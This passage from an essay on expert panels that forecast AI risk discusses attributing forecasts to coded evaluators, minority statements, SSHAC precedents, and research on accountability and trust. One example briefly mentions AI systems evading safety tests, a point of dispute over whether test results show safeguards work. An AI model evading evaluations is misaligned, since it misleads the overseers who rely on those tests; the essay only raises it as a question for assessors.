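Readers can find out whose judgement produced a number only if they can tell the panel members apart. Names are the most informative way to identify members, because readers can look up each person's expertise, employer and past statements. But naming members also makes it harder for them to give an unpopular forecast or change their minds in public. Full anonymity protects members who forecast honestly, but it prevents readers from checking for conflicts of interest.

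In a level 4 earthquake study, each expert writes a report on their own model and the reasons for it, and the NRC recommends attaching all of these reports to the final document. In a level 3 study, the team documents one shared model, so readers can trace a weight to the team but usually not to a person.

An AI panel could publish its members' names and affiliations but attribute each member's forecasts and reasons to a consistent code, such as "Evaluator 2", without publishing a key. A code is much more useful than "one member thought" because it lets readers compare the same person's answers. They might notice that Evaluator 2 argued that test results were poor evidence of evasion but relied on them to argue that safeguards work. With three evaluators, colleagues will probably guess who is who, so the convener should promise members only that the public record won't link their names to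 their answers. Each brief should state its author's role, whether or not it names the author.

A minority statement is for disagreements that do not fit the record's format. A member might think that the panel misread a study, left out a risk model or asked the wrong question. For example, someone who runs a payment system might object that counting only unauthorised actions excludes the kind of loss she considers most likely. A member who only has a different forecast does not need a minority statement, because the record already contains that forecast and the reasons for it.

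The most useful dissenting statements follow the same pattern as the entries. The member identifies the finding she rejects, gives her evidence and her own estimate, and states what would change her mind. The panel replies in a paragraph. Without this option, members who disagree must either refuse to sign or bargain for vaguer wording, and the bargaining leaves no record. A member could also threaten to write an embarrassing statement unless the others soften a conclusion. A word limit and an early deadline would leave less room for such threats.

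The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the panel existed, proposed both notes of dissenting opinions and a system of voting. An advisory council could amend the report's language, and if necessary approve the final text, by a two-thirds majority. This might win political support, but it would complicate the record, because a reader who disputed an amended sentence would need to know that the council had changed it, what the scientists had written before, and whether they still agreed with it.

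### Accuracy and trust

The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, published in 2012, lists more accurate assessments, transparent documentation and greater assurance for regulators among its objectives for the process. It does not measure what the documentation contributes to any of them.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for either or both forecast better than those who answered for neither. Answering for results improved people's own accuracy more than answering for reasoning did. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read what they shared became more accurate.

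This suggests that on an AI panel, written reasons may help the other evaluators and later panels more than they help the writer. The evidence is indirect, because the tournament's questions resolved within months and the forecasters did not keep entries with objections and replies. Scores on short-term questions would be worth adding to an AI panel's record, since they would make members accountable for results too.

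Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that reports of disagreement among experts tended to make audiences less trusting or less persuaded, while technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually did no harm. A panel that publishes its disputes may therefore lose some public trust, though a regulator who spends a week with the record might react differently from someone who reads a short news story.

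Higher trust would be a success only if the assessment deserved it. A convener could test this by giving officials the same assessment with or without the entries, and planting a false probability in half the copies of each version. Murray's team did something similar when it sent a cybersecurity expert three falsified estimates. If officials with the entries caught more of the planted errors, the record would be worth the ten hours. If the entries only made officials more confident in sound and faulty copies alike, the panel would be better off without the entries.
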